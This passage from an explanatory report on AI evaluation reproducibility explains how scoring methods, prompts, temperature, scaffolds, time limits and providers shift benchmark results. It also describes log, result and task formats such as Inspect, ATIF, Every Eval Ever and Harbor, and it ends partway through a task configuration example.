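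Multiplying token probabilities can favour short answers. Suppose answer A has three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and answer B has six tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The product is 0.125 for A and 0.047 for B, so the harness picks A, although the model gave each token of B a higher probability. An evaluator can correct for length, in which case the harness would pick B.

The harness ranked Falcon 40B ahead of LLaMA 65B, while the other two programs ranked Falcon 40B well behind. It also scored GPT-NeoX 20B at one third, while the others scored it close to the 25% expected from guessing. So no formula could convert one column of the table into another. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning its whole leaderboard.

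Arithmetic can fix the similar problem with perplexity. The two figures that Batzner and colleagues give for Llama-2-7B, 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, come from the same total error, so the ratio of their logarithms is the number of tokens per word:

ln 8.79 / ln 5.47 = 2.174 / 1.699 = 1.28.

Confusing per-token with per-word perplexity could reverse a conclusion. Suppose a researcher compresses Llama-2-7B to save memory and measures a perplexity of 6.0 per token. Comparing that with a published figure of 8.79 per word would make compression seem to have improved the model. But 6.0 per token is 6.0^1.28, or about 9.9, per word, so compression made the model worse.

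### Prompts and temperature

Evaluators still write their own versions of simple tests. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared four implementations of GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The questions and answers were the same in all four, but the instructions and default settings were not:

| Implementation | Default temperature | Asks the model to think step by step | Tells the model how to state its answer |
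|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | 0 (for models reached over the internet) | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | 0.5 | Yes | Yes, on the last line |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | 1.0 | No | Yes, as a letter |
| Groq's openbench | 0.5 | No | Yes, on the last line |

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much within a single implementation.

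The small number of questions explains much of this. If a model scores 77% on 198 questions, the standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance error in the score, is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) = 0.030, or about 3 points.

A 95% confidence interval stretches about two standard errors either way, from 71% to 83%, which covers every average that Epoch AI found.

### Why two runs need a paired comparison

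The standard error of 3 points describes how much the score might change with a fresh set of 198 similar questions. Two runs of GPQA Diamond use the same questions, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores. An analyst who ignores this and treats the runs as unrelated would calculate a standard error of about 4.2 points for the difference, and would conclude that chance could easily produce a 6-point gap.

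A paired comparison goes question by question and looks only at those where the runs disagree. If b questions are right only in run A, c are right only in run B, and there are n questions in total, then

standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Here are two invented pairs of runs. In both pairs, run A scores 79.8% and run B scores 73.7%.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
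| Right in both runs | 144 | 122 |
| Right only in run A | 14 | 36 |
| Right only in run B | 2 | 24 |
| Wrong in both runs | 38 | 16 |
| Gap | 6.1 points | 6.1 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.0 points | 3.9 points |

In the first pair, the gap is three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the second, it is only about 1.6 times, so chance could well explain it. Nobody could tell the two pairs apart from the published percentages, so the analyst needs the individual records, as with the painkiller trials.

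### The same test, ten times over

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the same test is repeated unchanged. They tested agents, which are models working inside scaffolds, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in software projects. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

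For example, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% in one scaffold, with runs ranging from 28.8% to 32.4% and a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The standard-error formula gives 2.1 points for that score on 500 tasks. The runs varied less than that because they all used the same tasks.

Repeated runs of a model can differ even at a temperature of 0, where it should always choose its most probable token. Computers round their calculations slightly differently depending on, for instance, how a server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a fault in Django, a web programming tool. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and ended with a patch in the wrong place, while the second searched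 the whole directory and solved the problem.

Temperature can matter more than it did in Epoch AI's test. Setting it to 0 cut DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, but made no clear difference for another model, Devstral-2. A setting that doesn't hurt one model on a multiple-choice test may still lower another model's score on a long task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator would typically need about nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Many published scores come from a single run. Evaluators who repeat the test also need to say what they count as success. In the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. This resembles the two painkiller teams' different definitions of "responded", and the log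 of each attempt would solve the problem in the same way.

### Scaffolds

The choice of scaffold can change a score much more than chance does. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent and 34.9% in a more elaborate one called R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained with R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 led by 32 points in nano-agent but by only half a point in R2E-Gym.

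The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project based at Princeton University, looked for such effects across nine models and nine benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Anthropic's Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. Testing GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and testing Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points. The team also built a general-purpose scaffold and compared it with scaffolds designed for specific benchmarks. The specialised scaffolds did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified.

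Records that Batzner and colleagues collected from the same leaderboard show two models changing places on the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard:

| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% (23 tasks) | 42.2% (19 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% (19 tasks) | 77.8% (35 tasks) |

The older model leads by only four tasks in CORE-Agent, which could be luck, but the newer model leads by 16 in Claude Code, which is much harder to attribute to luck. Someone who saw only the CORE-Agent results would badly underestimate Opus 4.5.

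It is tempting to answer this with a longer test. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show why that often fails. They estimate reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking reflects only lasting differences between the models. In simplified notation, their formula is

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s)).

The reliability of a test with t tasks and s scaffolds is M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s)). M is the variation due to lasting differences between models, T is the variation due to some models suiting particular tasks, S is the variation due to some models suiting particular scaffolds, and R is all other variation. More tasks shrink T/t and R/(t × s) but do not change S/s. If M is 1, S is 2 and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 2/2), or 0.5, however many tasks the evaluator adds.

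Hardy and colleagues used the Princeton data to estimate how reliably benchmarks rank AI systems. The reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for particular combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark, for the models themselves. On Online Mind2Web, even infinitely many extra tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. The estimates for single benchmarks are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The team also projected that pooling all nine benchmarks, without increasing the total number of tasks, would raise reliability from about 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75.

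Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It recommends using one standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

### Time and memory

An agent also needs a computer to work on, and the evaluator decides how much memory and time it gets. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) showed that these choices alone can shift scores on programming tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of time limits on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks by typing commands.

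At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, than in a scaffold called Terminus-2. With up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had lowered scores mostly by slowing the models down. Across all the agents at the standard limits, more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, though each scaffold ran a different set of models.

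Some limits were too tight, and on some tasks even the reference solution reached the memory or disk limit. The task writers had based the time and memory limits on their own use. The systems that run the tasks also enforce memory limits differently. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, it guaranteed each task its specified resources but allowed up to three times as much. Buchanan and colleagues instead raised the limits on the faulty tasks, aiming for at least one and a half times what the reference solution and the marking program needed.

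Terminal-Bench later adopted Anthropic's approach for version 4.0. Its developers ran the tasks with plenty of spare capacity and looked for limits that would not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output cap. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and the developers had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs. The same limit can therefore affect one model more than another. A score under a tight limit measures speed as well as ability, which isn't necessarily unfair, since someone waiting for a repair cares how long it takes.

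### The company that runs the model

Many companies offer the same open models over the internet. When Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, every model's score varied by provider. Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived, and others returned empty or shortened answers. One provider, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the setting that controls gpt-oss's reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

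In the experiment, Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if it still produced an error after three retries. Epoch AI normally resolves errors before it publishes a score, so the experiment shows what can go wrong when an evaluator is careless and doesn't measure the inaccuracy of Epoch AI's published results. The interface used to connect to a model may also affect its score. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one, though it has a reason to promote its own.

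Evaluators cannot always tell which model they have tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model with a different version without announcing it or changing the name. They also found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, could by default supply versions of a model that differed in numerical precision under the same name.

### What happened when researchers repeated old tests

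Batzner and colleagues reran three older models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with HELM's published records. They put both sets of records in their common format and matched them using a code calculated from the text of each question and its correct answer. This worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

The three failures were all on a test called Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item. Each set of records held 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but none of the questions were the same. HELM picks questions at random from a table, using a fixed starting number so that everyone gets the same selection. An update to pandas, a common data-handling program, had changed the order of the table's rows, so HELM picked different questions from the same starting number.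 An analyst who joined the records by identification number would have compared answers to unrelated questions. The Alzheimer's codes have the same weakness, since "Word 1" can be a different word in each trial.

On a reasoning test, the published answers from Pythia-6.9B were all empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and a few correct answers. In the published run, the model's answers began with a new line, which HELM's settings treated as the signal to stop, so the software cut everything after it. The published run probably used an outside provider, Together AI, while the rerun used a local copy of the model.

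Chance seems to explain a third difference. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the original and repeated scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. The test uses a temperature of 1.0, so answers vary. If a model has a probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs agree on it with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This is 50% when p is 0.5 and about 92% when p is 0.96 or 0.04. We would therefore expect 92% agreement if, on most questions, each model was either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The published records listed a setting of five answers per question but stored only one.

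The common format revealed these discrepancies but not their causes. To find those, the researchers had to go back to HELM's original files and old versions of its software.

### Better records or a common procedure?

Better records would let an analyst correct for some of these differences after the test. Where that isn't possible, the records can only show that two scores are not comparable, and somebody has to run both models in the same way to compare them.

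| Cause of the difference | What better records make possible | When evaluators need a common procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token or per word | Converting one to the other from the token and word counts | Not needed |
| Method of marking MMLU | Marking the answers again, if the log holds the probabilities | If the log holds only "right" or "wrong" |
| Different questions under the same numbers | Comparing only the questions that match | If few or none match |
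| Empty answers and provider errors | Separating them from wrong answers | To find out what the model would have answered |
| Prompt, temperature or scaffold | Seeing that the tests differed | To find out how each model does under the same conditions |
| Time and memory limits | Seeing which attempts ran out | To find out whether those attempts would have succeeded |

The cases in the last two rows resemble the painkiller trial in which patients recorded their pain just before a dose. A log can show that an agent stopped after 15 minutes, but not what it would have done in the next hour.

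Two evaluators can follow the same procedure exactly and still get different scores by chance, so they have to repeat the test and publish the spread. Evaluators can do little about a provider that replaces a model without announcing it. They would record the same name and settings for two different models, and only the provider could tell them about the change.

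## What do AI evaluation logs and result schemas record?

Batzner and colleagues could investigate HELM's old scores because HELM had saved the questions, answers and settings from the original runs. Other harnesses save similar information in different layouts, so an analyst who combines their results has to convert them first, as the drug companies did for the Alzheimer's database. Several groups have now written common formats for this purpose.

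### Inside an Inspect log

Inspect is an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It writes a log for every test, including tests that fail partway. UK AISI's *Log Files* lists the main parts:

| Part of the log | What it holds |
|---|---|
| status | Whether the run finished, failed or stopped early |
| eval | The task, dataset, model, settings and software versions |
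| plan | The steps in the test and the generation settings, such as temperature |
| samples | Each attempt at an item, with the model's output and score |
| results | The overall scores |
| stats | Running times and the number of tokens used |
| error | The error that stopped the run, if one did |

A "sample" in Inspect is one attempt at one item. Its record contains the question, the correct answer, the messages between the model and its tools, the final output and the score. It also includes any errors, even those that Inspect resolved by retrying, and any limit that stopped the attempt. An analyst can therefore distinguish an agent that ran out of time from one that finished with a wrong answer.

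The way an evaluator handles errors can change a score noticeably. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and the provider returns an error for the other 10. The score is 70% if the errors count as wrong answers and 78% if the evaluator leaves them out. Inspect records separate counts for scored and unscored items, so a reader can see which method the evaluator used.

UK AISI's field-by-field reference, *inspect_ai.log*, shows that a log can also hold package versions and the exact revision of the test's source code. A flag marks runs in which the code had changed since that revision. These details matter because a software update can accidentally change a test, as when the pandas update gave HELM different questions.

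Inspect can export the settings from a log and use them to run the test again. The new run may still give different answers, by chance or because the provider has changed the model. For several large providers, Inspect also saves each request's identifier, so an evaluator who suspects a change can ask the provider about a specific answer.

Logs can reach several gigabytes, partly because a scaffold usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 100-step run produces a conversation of 100,000 tokens but sends 5.05 million tokens in total (1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000). Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses its files better, which makes the logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller.

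Inspect lets evaluators correct scoring mistakes after a run. It keeps the old score, the editor's name and the reason for the change, and recalculates the overall result. A dishonest user could still alter the file by other means. AISI warns that "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it", and that rerunning a stranger's log can execute code named in the log.

### The same facts in other harnesses

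HELM spreads a run over several files, while EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness puts overall results in one file and individual answers in others:

| What an analyst needs | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | scenario_state.json | A samples file for each task, if the user chose to save one |
| Score on each item | per_instance_stats.json | The same samples file |
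| Overall scores | stats.json, which may be missing | A results file |
| Settings | run_spec.json and scenario_state.json | The results file |

If a user of lm-evaluation-harness doesn't save the samples, only the overall scores survive, and no later conversion can recover the individual answers.

Converting between formats can introduce errors even in simple fields. For each metric, lm-evaluation-harness has a field for whether a higher score is better, while Every Eval Ever has one for whether a lower score is better. Copying "true" from one to the other would reverse the ranking of the models.

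### Following an agent step by step

Agent logs are also incompatible, because products such as Claude Code and Codex each have their own format. Harbor, a framework for running and testing agents, converts these logs to the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF). A trajectory is the full history of one run, divided into numbered steps.

The guide Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* gives the example of a user who asks for the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Step 2, in which the agent looks up the price, contains these fields:

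| Field | Contents in step 2 |
|---|---|
| source | agent |
| reasoning_content | The agent's reason for using a search tool |
| tool_calls | A request to the tool financial_search for the price of GOOGL, labelled call_price_1 |
| observation | The tool's reply, a price of $185.35, with the same label |
| metrics | 520 tokens read, 80 tokens written, a cost of $0.00045 |

The shared label connects each reply to its request, which is useful when an agent calls several tools at once. Harbor's validator checks these labels, the numbering of the steps and the format of the timestamps, but it can't check whether $185.35 was the right price. The guide's main fields also don't record whether the agent succeeded at its task, so the score has to be recorded separately.

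Some agents report only running totals, which Harbor turns into figures for each step. If an agent's total rises from 520 to 1,120 tokens, the new step used 600.

Conversion also makes a run easier to move between agents. According to Harbor's *loading trajectories*, an agent's own log keeps every detail but works only with the same agent, while any agent that supports ATIF can load an ATIF file. A developer who needs every detail of a run therefore needs the original log as well.

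Projects other than Harbor also support ATIF. The Go programming language project has written code for it, and NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* describes a tool that exports version 1.7. In that version, a main agent's file can contain the complete runs of the helper agents it started. Harbor's guide lists version 1.4 as current, while an independent package called *atif* implements version 1.8. Anyone who pools trajectories may therefore have to reconcile versions, as happens with SDTM.

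### The five blocks of Every Eval Ever

An Inspect log or a trajectory describes a run in detail, but many published results are just a number in a paper. Batzner and colleagues designed Every Eval Ever to hold both. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, the project grew out of a workshop at the AI conference NeurIPS 2024. About 40 researchers gave the designers structured comments, and about 110 others commented informally.

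The designers added a field only if at least one existing harness or publication reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for understanding or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to report it. This was more cautious than CDISC's approach to Alzheimer's disease, where scientists began by listing what a trial needed to record. The designers' approach makes the schema easier to fill in, but a fact that nobody yet reports cannot get its own field, however useful it would be.

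The schema has five blocks:

| Block | What it records |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether the result comes from a run or from a publication |
| Model | The model's name and developer, and the online platform or local software that ran it |
| Configuration | Temperature, length limits and other generation settings |
| Results | The score, its possible range and whether lower is better |
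| Individual items | The prompt, answer and score for each item, in an optional companion file |

A short record for an invented test might look like this:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "sums-100/example-lab/model-x/1767225600",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1767225600",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example University",
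    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "inspect_ai", "version": "0.3.206"},
  "model_info": {
    "id": "example-lab/model-x",
    "inference_platform": "openrouter"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "sums-100",
    "source_data": {"dataset_name": "sums-100", "source_type": "other"},
    "score_details": {"score": 0.83},
    "metric_config": {
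      "score_type": "continuous",
      "max_score": 1,
      "min_score": 0,
      "lower_is_better": false
    },
    "generation_config": {"generation_args": {"temperature": 0}}
  }]
}
```

Here a university tested another organisation's model on 100 sums, and the model scored 83%. The long number is the record's creation time in seconds since the start of 1970, which corresponds to midnight on 1 January 2026. The test itself may have taken place much earlier.

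The companion file has a line for each item, and an identifier links each line to the main record. Besides the question, the answers and the score, a line can hold the tokens used, the response time and any error. It must contain one output for a single question, or a list of messages for a longer conversation or an agent's run. It can also contain the code that Batzner and colleagues used to match HELM's questions.

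### Why incomplete and duplicate records are allowed

If the university had not recorded the temperature, it could leave out the last line of settings and the record would still be valid. It must fill in the harness field, but it may write "unknown". Batzner and colleagues chose loose requirements because strict ones would have excluded most existing results. As a result, a record can pass every check and still lack the facts an analyst needs to compare it with another.

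The project also gives each run a random identifier instead of calculating one from the model, benchmark and settings. Two runs with identical settings can give different scores, and many published results leave out the settings. An identifier calculated from those fields could make two separate runs look like one.

Random identifiers can cause the opposite problem, making two copies of one result look like two runs. Suppose three records give a model scores of 60%, 60% and 75%. If all three are separate runs, the average is 65%. If the two 60% scores are the same result, which one contributor copied from a paper and another from a leaderboard, there are two runs and the average is 67.5%. The project's software warns about likely duplicates but accepts them, and leaves analysts to decide which to remove.

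### Converters, checks and corrections

Most contributors use converters to produce these records. The project has them for Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness, and volunteers have added others for public leaderboards. Software checks that each submission has the required fields and the right types of value before a maintainer accepts it.

A converter needs a rule for handling missing information. If lm-evaluation-harness gives no numeric score for an item, its converter enters a score of 0 and marks the answer as incorrect. Counting these zeros would make the model look worse than it was, and the schema's checks would not catch the error because 0 is a valid score. SDTM uses "NOT DONE" to keep missing results distinct from actual ones.

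Maintainers do not overwrite an accepted record, since that could change the results of studies that had already used it. If two valid evaluations disagree, the repository keeps both, and the project does not decide which is correct. For example, LLaMA 65B's conflicting MMLU scores can each have a record that names the harness used, so readers know where to look for the cause of the difference.

The maintainers have also proposed rules for handling errors. A corrected record would get a new identifier, and a note on the old record would point to the new one. A retracted record would stay in the repository with a warning and the reason for the retraction. When Batzner and colleagues wrote their account, no dispute had yet tested these rules.

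Anyone can propose a change to the schema. Maintainers approve small additions themselves and open larger changes to public discussion. If they can't reach a consensus, they decide by majority and record the objections. By July 2026, according to EvalEval's *Review summary*, contributors to a review of the schema had left 79 open comments. One bug, since closed, had given two different science tests, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, the same filename, although filenames were supposed to be unique.

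### What 230,000 results reveal

On 4 May 2026 the repository held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors had converted the results from 31 formats. The model count is probably too high, because the repository treats different spellings of a name as different models. Its list of the most tested models includes "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" with 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with 604. If these are the same model, it should rank second, just ahead of GPT-4, instead of seventh and eighth.

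Many settings are missing from the results. If each format is weighted equally, 27% of results include the inference platform (the online service that ran the model) and 23% include the temperature. But across all results, only about 2% include the platform.

The two figures for the platform differ because one is an average across formats and the other is a share of all results, and the formats vary enormously in size. Suppose one format has 9,800 results and never names the platform, while another has 200 and always does. The average across the two formats is 50%, but only 2% of the results (200 of 10,000) name a platform.

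The project's table lists 2,383 results with a named platform, which is closer to 1% of the total than 2%. One source may be part of the reason: alphaXiv, a website for research papers, supplied 71% of the results in the repository, and papers often leave out such details. But other large sources must leave the field blank too, because even if none of the 2,383 results came from alphaXiv, they would make up less than 4% of the results from everywhere else.

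Some blank platform fields may be correct, because the field is for models that evaluators reach through an online service. The schema has another field for software that runs a model locally. The 2% figure may therefore understate how often evaluators named the platform when the field applied. An analyst can't tell from a blank field whether the evaluator ran the model locally or left out the platform.

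Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all these tests would cost between about $4,000 and $370,000. The estimates assume 1,000 questions per test, with 100 tokens in each question and 20 in each answer. Their middle estimate uses prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and adds 60% for a second model that marks the answers:

230,000 × (0.16 × $3 + 0.032 × $15) = about $221,000.

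Reasoning models and agents often write thousands of tokens per task, so the true cost could be much higher. But reusing a stored score saves this money only if the record contains what the new study needs. If a paper reports only an overall score, someone who wants to know which questions the model got wrong has to run the evaluation again.

### The case for releasing every answer

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish the result for each item along with the overall score. To show that this is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Some of the data came from earlier collections such as HELM.

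OpenEval arranges its records by question, while Every Eval Ever arranges them by run. An example record on the OpenEval website starts with a conversation from WildBench, a test based on real user requests. It then gives the answer from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the score of 0.78 that another model, GPT-4o, gave that answer, and the checklist GPT-4o used. The record also separates the original question from the text the model received, so an analyst can see whether an evaluator changed the wording.

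With enough responses, researchers can look for faulty questions. A good question should usually be easier for strong models than for weak ones. Researchers measure this with an item's discrimination, the correlation between the models' scores on that item and their totals on all the others. Here are two invented questions:

| | Correct answers on the other 99 questions | Question 1 | Question 2 |
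|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | Wrong | Right |
| Model B | 40 | Wrong | Right |
| Model C | 60 | Right | Wrong |
| Model D | 80 | Right | Wrong |

Question 1 has a discrimination of 0.89 and question 2 has a discrimination of −0.89. The answer key for question 2 might be wrong, or the question might be ambiguous. With only four models, the negative value could also be due to chance.

The OpenEval team ran this analysis on 567 questions from MMLU, using 66 models, and on 1,000 questions from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using 72 newer models. One MMLU question had a discrimination of 0.84, while two others had values near zero or negative. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of questions with low discrimination, which suggests that its developers removed some bad ones. Although experts had reviewed MMLU-Pro, some of its questions still failed to separate strong models from weak ones. Many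 others had become very easy for the newer models.

These results show which questions may contain mistakes, but someone still has to read each one and check its answer. The two groups of models also differed, which could explain part of the contrast between the benchmarks.

bAbI Task 15, a test of simple deduction, had a different problem. In one item, the model is given the facts that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and has to name the animal Emily fears. The researchers grouped the items by which models tended to get them right. If the test measured only deduction, an item's answer shouldn't determine its group. But all 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. A model may therefore gain or lose points partly because it tends to guess certain animals, and its overall score would not show this.

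The strongest objection to publishing test items is that developers may train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and make the test useless. The OpenEval team replies that published items are also easier for developers to filter out of training data and for outsiders to check. Filtering only helps if developers do it. The team also suggests delaying publication or limiting access to approved researchers, which would protect a test better while it is in use.

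Evaluators could also publish each item's identifier and score but keep its text secret. Analysts could then make paired comparisons of two models and find items with negative discrimination, but they couldn't read those items to find out what was wrong.

Publishing the answers also takes work. The harness has already produced them, so evaluators don't have to run the test again, but somebody must convert, check and store them. Shared converters reduce this work for each evaluator. The OpenEval team acknowledges that maintaining a common collection would still require continuing effort from many people.

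### How the schemas compare with SDTM

A trial participant has two possible counterparts in an AI evaluation. For keeping records, the model is the participant and the items are questions on a form, as in SDTM's questionnaire table. For calculating a margin of error, the items are more like patients, because a benchmark with more items gives a more precise score. The table below uses the first comparison:

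| In SDTM | Closest match in Every Eval Ever | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Participant identifier, USUBJID | Model identifier | One model can appear under several names, and a provider can change the model behind a name |
| Domain, such as vital signs | Type of interaction: one question, a conversation or an agent's run | The type describes the form of the test and not what it measures |
| Controlled terminology | Short lists of allowed values for a few fields | No required list covers benchmarks, metrics or harnesses |
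| Original and standardised results | The model's full output and the answer that software extracted from it | Extracting an answer can introduce errors that converting a unit would not |
| "NOT DONE" | An optional error field for each item | A converter may enter a missing score as 0 |
| Supplemental qualifier | A field called additional_details | Contributors choose what to put there and what to call it |

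The last row shows a weakness that both standards share. Evaluators often include a few solved examples in the prompt, as all three programs did in the MMLU comparison. The number of examples can affect the score, but the lm-evaluation-harness converter has to put it in additional_details. Another contributor could put the same number there under a different name. An analyst would then have to match the two names by hand, as someone pooling trials has to match two sponsors' variables for an interrupted dose. ATIF has similar "extra" fields throughout.

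The biggest gap is in shared definitions. CDISC's lists give each blood pressure test a code and a definition, but Every Eval Ever has no comparable dictionary of AI tests. In the July 2026 review, the field that identifies the metric drew more comments than any other. Contributors also reported that people who had not used a standard harness filled in the harness name in many different ways.

Even a field with a fixed list of values can be unclear. Every Eval Ever records whether the model's developer or a third party ran the test. If a company tests its own model and the website LLM Stats republishes the score, labeling the result "third party" would wrongly suggest that the test was independent. In July, contributors were still discussing a fix that would classify such results by who ran the test and list the website separately.

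The schema also has no way to mark a score as an average of several benchmarks. HELM publishes a "mean win rate", which summarises how often a model beats other models, and the repository stores it in the same form as the score on a single test. One contributor to the review said their software had to infer which entries were summaries. If it got this wrong, it would count the same performance twice.

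Every Eval Ever also has no equivalent of CDISC's therapeutic-area standards. A similar guide for coding agents could define what counts as an attempt, list the time and memory limits to record, and explain how to report a task that the agent solved in two of five attempts. The schema can hold most of these facts, but evaluators have to agree separately on what to record and what the terms mean.

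### Tests that don't fit

Every Eval Ever works best for text-based tests of a single model. Batzner and colleagues say it only partly supports tests with images or sound, rankings based on people's preferences, and tests of several agents working together. They also warn that companies can leave out important settings and that volunteers will make mistakes that the automatic checks miss.

Systems that combine several models are especially hard to describe in Every Eval Ever, because each record covers one model. A company might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, then publish one score for the whole system. Inspect can already record which models played which role in a run, and when one model replaced another. Every Eval Ever's maintainers plan to support such systems in a later, more modular version of the schema.

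## How do shared task formats keep an AI test the same?

An evaluation log describes a test that has already run, but someone who wants to run the same test elsewhere also needs the test itself. A multiple-choice benchmark is easy to share because each question, its possible answers and the correct letter fit on one line of a file. An agent's task has more parts. To test whether an agent can repair a program that sorts dates in the wrong order, for example, the evaluator needs an instruction, a computer with the faulty program on it, permissions (such as whether the agent may use the internet), a time limit, and a scoring program that checks the repair.

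A task's difficulty depends on its environment as well as its instruction. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), which tests agents in simulated companies, experts built separate environments for the same tasks. A task's pass rate differed by an average of 6.6 percentage points between two experts' versions.

Sharing agent tasks also takes a lot of programming. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) count more than 200 new agent benchmarks since 2024, which set up the computer and score the result in different ways. If every benchmark needs its own connection to every agent, 80 benchmarks and 22 agents need 80 × 22 = 1,760 connections. With a shared format, each benchmark and agent needs only one, for a total of 80 + 22 = 102. Harbor, the framework behind the ATIF trajectory format, supported roughly 80 benchmarks and 22 agents in May 2026.

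### The METR Task Standard

METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, made an early attempt at a shared format, the METR Task Standard. Each task is a Python program. METR's template also has places for automatic tests, documentation and notes from a trial run.

The program can request a machine with a number of processors and an amount of memory within set ranges, and can name one of four types of graphics processor (GPU). It also lists the files to copy onto the machine and the commands to run there. METR requires the setup to fail if any of those files is missing, so an agent never starts work without them. But a range lets evaluators use different machines. If a task asks for two to eight processors, one evaluator can provide two and another eight, and the agent with eight may finish its calculations much sooner.

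METR thought the standard made tasks easier to write and share, but warned that it might not support every use. A shared task is also useful only while somebody maintains software that can run it. METR built its own software, Vivaria, to run the tasks, but now recommends Inspect for new projects and says it is moving its own evaluations there (*Vivaria*). Vivaria still works, but METR is winding down work on new features.

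### Inside a Harbor task

The team behind Terminal-Bench created the Harbor format to fix problems with its earlier one. A Harbor task is a folder. The date-sorting task might look like this:

```
fix-dates/
├── instruction.md
├── task.toml
├── environment/
│   └── Dockerfile
├── tests/
│   └── test.sh
└── solution/
    └── solve.sh
```

The file instruction.md contains the text that the agent receives, such as "Repair sort_dates.py so that it puts the oldest date first." The file task.toml holds the settings. Using the fields in Harbor's *Task Structure*, it could contain:

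```toml
schema_version = "1.1"

[task]
name = "example-lab/fix-dates"

[agent]
timeout_sec = 1800.0
user = "agent"

[verifier]
timeout_sec = 120.0
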